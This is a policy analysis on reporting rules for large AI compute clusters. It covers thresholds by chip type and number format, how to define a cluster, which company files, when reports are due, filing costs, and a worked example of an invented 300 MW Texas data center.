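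The choice of number format also matters more with Rubin. SemiAnalysis puts Rubin's 16-bit speed at about 1.6 times the GB200's, but its 8-bit and 4-bit speeds at about 3.5 times. At 8 bits, 5,700 Rubins would reach 10^20 operations per second. At the 4-bit speed Nvidia gives for training, 2,900 would be enough, and they would draw about 7 MW at most. Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellite images to stop being useful below about 10 MW.

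Naming 16-bit arithmetic would have been the obvious fix in 2023. It is a worse choice now, because most frontier training runs use 8-bit numbers, as far as Epoch AI knows. A drafter could instead write "2 × 10^20 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, without sparsity". This would still mean 101,000 H100s, or 40,000 GB200s, but only 11,400 Rubins. Borrowing the score from US export controls would give the same numbers, provided the rule used each chip's highest score. (A Rubin scores about 64,000 at 16 bits and 140,000 at 8 bits.)

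Any threshold gives companies a reason to stay just under it. Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers* reports that analysts raised this worry about the 75 MW threshold in Texas. One remedy is to add a lower threshold, set in megawatts, that requires very little. Anyone with a data center of more than, say, 25 MW of IT power would either file a full report or sign a one-page statement giving the number of AI chips there and explaining why the site is exempt. Utilities could supply a list of most such sites, and it would be much easier to punish an owner for a false statement than for not filing a report they never thought was due.

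### A fixed or a rising threshold

Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 launched in August 2024, while the record for IT power has doubled every ten months. If the 2023 trigger had risen as fast as the computing record since September 2024, it would now be about 1.4 × 10^21 operations per second at 16 bits. OpenAI's site in Abilene, at about 10^21, would not have to be reported. Colossus 2 would be borderline, because Epoch AI's late-November figure of 1.1 million H100-equivalents is below the trigger and its later figure of 1.475 million is just above.

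A fixed trigger has the opposite effect. The average site in Epoch AI's database has nearly 160 MW of IT power, enough for 2.2 × 10^20 operations per second with GB200s. Some of these sites have older chips or don't form a single cluster. Even so, a trigger of 10^20 would probably cover dozens of them today, compared with perhaps none when BIS sent out its survey in January 2024.

A higher threshold leaves officials with fewer reports to read, but it misses the smaller clusters that better algorithms are making more capable. A compromise would set the threshold at a tenth of the current record, but then a company couldn't tell whether it had to report until someone announced the record. Even that figure might be an outside estimate.

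A fixed number seems better, at least for the first few years, because companies can plan around it and filing costs them little. The law could let the authority change the number once a year, with six months' notice. The authority could then use the filings to see how many clusters a different number would add or remove.

### Building, campus or linked campuses

Counting each building as one cluster would be simplest for inspectors, but a company with smaller buildings could stay below the 2023 level. Each of the eight buildings in Abilene would exceed that level alone, since 50,000 GB200s do about 1.25 × 10^20 operations per second at 16 bits. Eight separate reports, however, would not show that the site runs on what Crusoe calls "a single integrated network fabric".

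Counting a whole campus as one cluster would be a mistake in Abilene for a different reason. Microsoft is taking two new buildings next to the eight that Crusoe has been building for OpenAI and Oracle, according to *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn't want* (O'Brien, 2026). All ten are on the same tract of land and have the same developer. A report for the campus would combine the computing power of two competitors, whose chips probably have no reason to share a network.

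It would also cover only a single campus. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* describes a second Stargate campus 20 km away, with 1,400 MW of planned IT power. A different developer, Vantage, is building it, but Oracle will again own the chips and OpenAI will use them. Epoch AI lists the two campuses separately, but if Oracle connected them with enough fiber, OpenAI might be able to train one model on both.

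Companies already train across greater distances. Google has used several data centers for Gemini, and in November 2025 Microsoft announced a dedicated network to let its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Georgia work on the same training jobs. BIS's 2024 definition might have covered such pairs, but any definition based on network speed becomes less effective as developers learn to train with less communication. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with around 5,000 chips each could carry out a large training run together.

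Outsiders have trouble telling even which buildings belong to a single project. In April 2026, Epoch AI removed six buildings from its entry for Meta's Prometheus after an industry expert said that five of them were not the ones Meta had retrofitted (Epoch AI, *Changelog*).

The simplest way to avoid these problems is to apply the trigger to the total capacity that one company owns or controls in the country. A company above the trigger would list every site with more than about 5 MW of AI hardware and state which buildings share a fast network, including links to other campuses. A company that split a cluster would then describe it differently but would still have to report. However, some companies with many small, unconnected sites would also have to file, even though none of their sites is a frontier cluster.

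### Who files when five companies are involved

Stargate Abilene has about as many parties as a data center can have.

| Role in Abilene | Company | What it knows at first hand |
|---|---|---|
| Host of the campus | Lancium | Who is building on the land |
| Developer and operator of the buildings | Crusoe | Power, cooling, turbines and construction dates |
| Investors | Blue Owl and Primary Digital | Ownership, financing and lease |
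| Leaseholder and chip owner | Oracle | Number and type of chips, network and delivery dates |
| User | OpenAI | What the chips are doing |

The Decoder's *Oracle drops $40 billion on Nvidia chips for OpenAI's Texas mega-facility* names Blue Owl and Crusoe as the facility's owners. DBTA's *Oracle Makes $40B Deal with NVIDIA for AI Data Center in Texas* reports that Oracle planned to buy around 400,000 chips, lease the site for 15 years and rent the computing power to OpenAI. Both articles rely on reporting by the *Financial Times*.

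Under the EU regulation, Crusoe would probably file as a colocation operator without naming Oracle or OpenAI. Under the 2024 US proposal, Oracle would have had to file because it acquired the chips. It is unclear whether Crusoe, as a developer, and OpenAI, as a user, would have had to file too. In Texas, the company that requests a grid connection answers the questions, and it may know little about the chips.

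The owner of the chips is the best party to file the main report because it knows how many chips there are and how they are connected, and it is usually the only party that can describe the whole cluster. It should have to name the operator of the buildings and every large user. If a different company operates the buildings, that company should send the authority a short notice naming the chip owner, so that the authority learns about the cluster from two sources.

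When a company builds its own cluster, it fills most or all of these roles, so it is clear who files. But the authority then has to get its second account from chip sellers, utilities or inspectors.

### How early to report

A project can change owners during construction. OpenAI considered expanding in Abilene but decided against it in March 2026, and Microsoft took over the extra buildings that month. In Wyoming, Crusoe chose a site, obtained approvals and planned the power supply before Google acquired it. In both cases, a report filed with the first permit application would have named the wrong company.

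Waiting until the cluster is running avoids such errors, but by then the authority has missed the whole construction period. Land clearing in Abilene began around the end of May 2024. In January 2025, the law firm that had advised one of the investors still described the tenant only as a "Fortune 100 hyperscale tenant" (Kirkland & Ellis, *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl Funds on JV and Financing*, 2025). Chips began to arrive in June 2025, and the first building was fully operational in late September.

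Requiring two reports would solve most of this. Whoever controls the land would send a brief notice when it orders the main power equipment, and anyone who buys the site would have to take over that duty. The chip owner would then file the full report within 30 days of ordering the chips, or six months before installing them if that is earlier. Both would have to report changes within a couple of weeks. Some of the first notices would be for projects that never get built, but a company that has paid for turbines or transformers is much more serious about building than one that has only joined the Texas queue.

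### What to ask

The full report could be short:

- the chip owner's parent company, the operator of the buildings, and anyone using more than a tenth of the capacity
- the location of each building, and which buildings share a fast network
- the model and number of AI chips in each building
- installed IT power, and the capacity of each power source, including on-site generation
- the month in which each stage is due to open, and later the month in which it did
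- a rough division of use between training models and running finished ones.

Filers should list chip models and numbers on the form instead of a total in operations per second. The authority can then calculate capacity the same way for every cluster, and recalculate it if it later changes the number format. The last item is the hardest to verify, and the authority could leave it out if it wants a rule it can enforce immediately. Annual energy use could reasonably be added once a site is running. Epoch AI says AI data centers typically draw 60–80% of their capacity on average, so a much lower figure might mean that the owner has not yet installed all the chips.

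### An invented 300 MW cluster in Texas

Suppose an AI company buys land in Texas in January 2027 to build a cluster for its own use, with 300 MW of IT power and its own gas turbines. The cluster could hold about 230,000 H100s, which could perform 2.3 × 10^20 16-bit operations per second. The company would more likely install at least 120,000 Rubins, which could perform at least 4.8 × 10^20. Either way, the cluster would be well above the 2023 US trigger.

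Relying on gas turbines is fairly common for a site like this. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) reports that at least three of the seven US Stargate sites will use on-site gas plants, and it lists no other power source for Shackelford.

The dates follow those in Abilene as closely as possible. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the time from land clearing to the first operational building at 16 months. According to Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene*, Crusoe took 13 months to build 360 MW of gas generation there, about enough for 300 MW of IT power with efficient cooling.

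- Month 1 (January 2027): the company buys the land through a subsidiary.
- Month 4: it starts clearing the land.
- Month 7: it applies for an air permit and starts preparing the ground for the turbines.
- Month 17 (May 2028): the cooling equipment is in place and the first chips arrive.
- Month 20 (August 2028): the turbines are finished and the first training run begins.

This is a fast schedule. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) gives a range of just over a year to about 3.6 years between construction and operation. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that thousands of people worked around the clock on the first two buildings in Abilene.

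The next table shows the earliest month in which each fact would become known. The US column assumes that BIS's 2024 proposal had become law. The Texas column applies only if the company also asks, in month 2, for a grid connection large enough to require the state's disclosures.

| Fact | US proposal | EU-style reporting | Texas law, with a grid request | Open-source tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
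| Existence | 13 | 29 | 2 | 7 |
| Location | 14, if BIS asks | 29, municipality only | 2 | 7 |
| Company behind it | 13 | 29 | 2, perhaps only the subsidiary | 7 or much later |
| IT power | 14, if BIS asks | 29 | 2, as a rough guess | 7 from turbines, 17 from cooling |
| Computing capacity | 14, if BIS asks | Never | Never | 17, as a rough estimate |
| Opening date | 13 or 14, as a plan | 29 | 2, as a plan | About 20 |
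| Training | 16, for a very large run | Never | Never | Usually never |

**The US proposal.** Each quarterly notice covered the following six months, so chips arriving in May 2028 would first appear in the notice due on January 15, 2028 (month 13). If BIS replied at once, the company's answers would be due in month 14, but BIS did not have to ask about location or capacity. If "developing" a cluster included clearing the land, the first notice could have been due as early as month 1, so leaving the word undefined may delay the first notice by a year.

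The US proposal is the only one of the four that would reveal the training run. A cluster with a theoretical maximum speed of 2.3 × 10^20 operations per second, running at 40% of that speed, would pass the separate threshold for models, 10^26 operations, in about two weeks. So the company would have to report a run planned for August in its April notice.

Under EU-style reporting, the company would file by May 15, 2029, nine months after the training run began. The report might also understate the cluster's power. If the company averaged installed power over all of 2028 and counted the cluster only from August, it would report 125 MW instead of 300 MW.

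**Texas law.** Without a grid request, the state would learn nothing from the large-load law, though it might still learn of the cluster through a registration or a survey. If a request covered the whole site, officials would learn the location and the expected demand of 360 to 420 MW. They would learn this in month 2, earlier than under any other system, but they would not know that the site was an AI cluster.

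**Open-source tracking.** Free satellite images would show the cleared land from month 4, but nobody would have a reason to look. The air permit application in month 7 would probably be the first useful lead. If the company avoided a permit by renting trailer-mounted turbines, as xAI did in Mississippi, outsiders might depend on local news. Once the cooling equipment is in place, analysts could usually estimate the IT power to within a factor of 1.4, in this case between 214 and 420 MW. They would then have to guess which chips were installed. If they assumed Rubins but the company had moved H100s from an older site, they would overestimate the 16-bit capacity by a factor of at least two, and the 8-bit capacity by more than four.

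The opening date is also uncertain, even at Abilene, one of the most closely watched sites in the world. In mid-April 2026, Epoch AI believed that four buildings there were running. On April 22, Oracle implied in a post that only two were, and Epoch AI moved its estimated start date for the next two from April 1 to late May and for the last two from July to November. Analysts could easily misdate the opening of the invented cluster by a month or two, and by more if the company said nothing.

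### A 60 MW cluster

A smaller self-built cluster falls close to the cutoff in nearly every rule. With 60 MW of IT power, it could run about 47,000 H100s, which would stay under the threshold of 10^20 operations per second at both 16 and 8 bits. The same power could run at least 24,000 Rubins. That many could do 9.6 × 10^19 operations per second at 16 bits, just under the threshold, and 4.2 × 10^20 at 8 bits, far above it.

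Suppose the company again buys the land in January 2027, installs Rubins from month 9 and starts training in month 12. The US notice would be due in month 4 if the 8-bit speed counted, and possibly never if only the 16-bit speed did. An EU-style report would follow in month 17. Texas would receive no report if the site made all its own power. If the site used the grid, its total demand would be 72 to 84 MW, depending on how efficient its cooling was, so it could fall above or below the state's 75 MW threshold.

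Open-source tracking would be less reliable for this cluster than for the larger one. A 60 MW building would still look like a data center to anyone who examined it, but Epoch AI prioritizes bigger sites. The company would have to file under a trigger of 2 × 10^20 operations per second at 8 bits if it used Rubins, and explain itself under the 25 MW rule if it used H100s.

### What filing would cost

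BIS expected its reports to take companies a total of 5,000 hours a year. At an assumed $200 an hour for engineers and lawyers, that would cost $1 million a year, or about $67,000 per company if 15 had to file and $200,000 if only five did. A report on clusters alone should cost less. If the first report takes 100 hours and each of four updates takes 20, a company would spend 180 hours, or $36,000, in the first year. The one-page statement for exempt sites might take an afternoon.

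Epoch AI estimates that an AI data center costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, including the chips. The 300 MW cluster would therefore cost around $11.4 billion, and even the $67,000 is less than 0.001% of that. If the hourly rate and the hours were both three times higher, the share would still be less than 0.01%.

Delay would cost far more. If the company's cost of capital is 10% a year, leaving an $11.4 billion cluster idle for a month costs about $95 million. Inside Climate News reported that lawyers for Crusoe made a similar complaint about Texas's review of private power deals, which they said could hold up developers for 180 days after they had invested billions. A reporting rule can avoid this cost by stating that once a company has filed, it may keep building and start training without waiting for the authority to reply.
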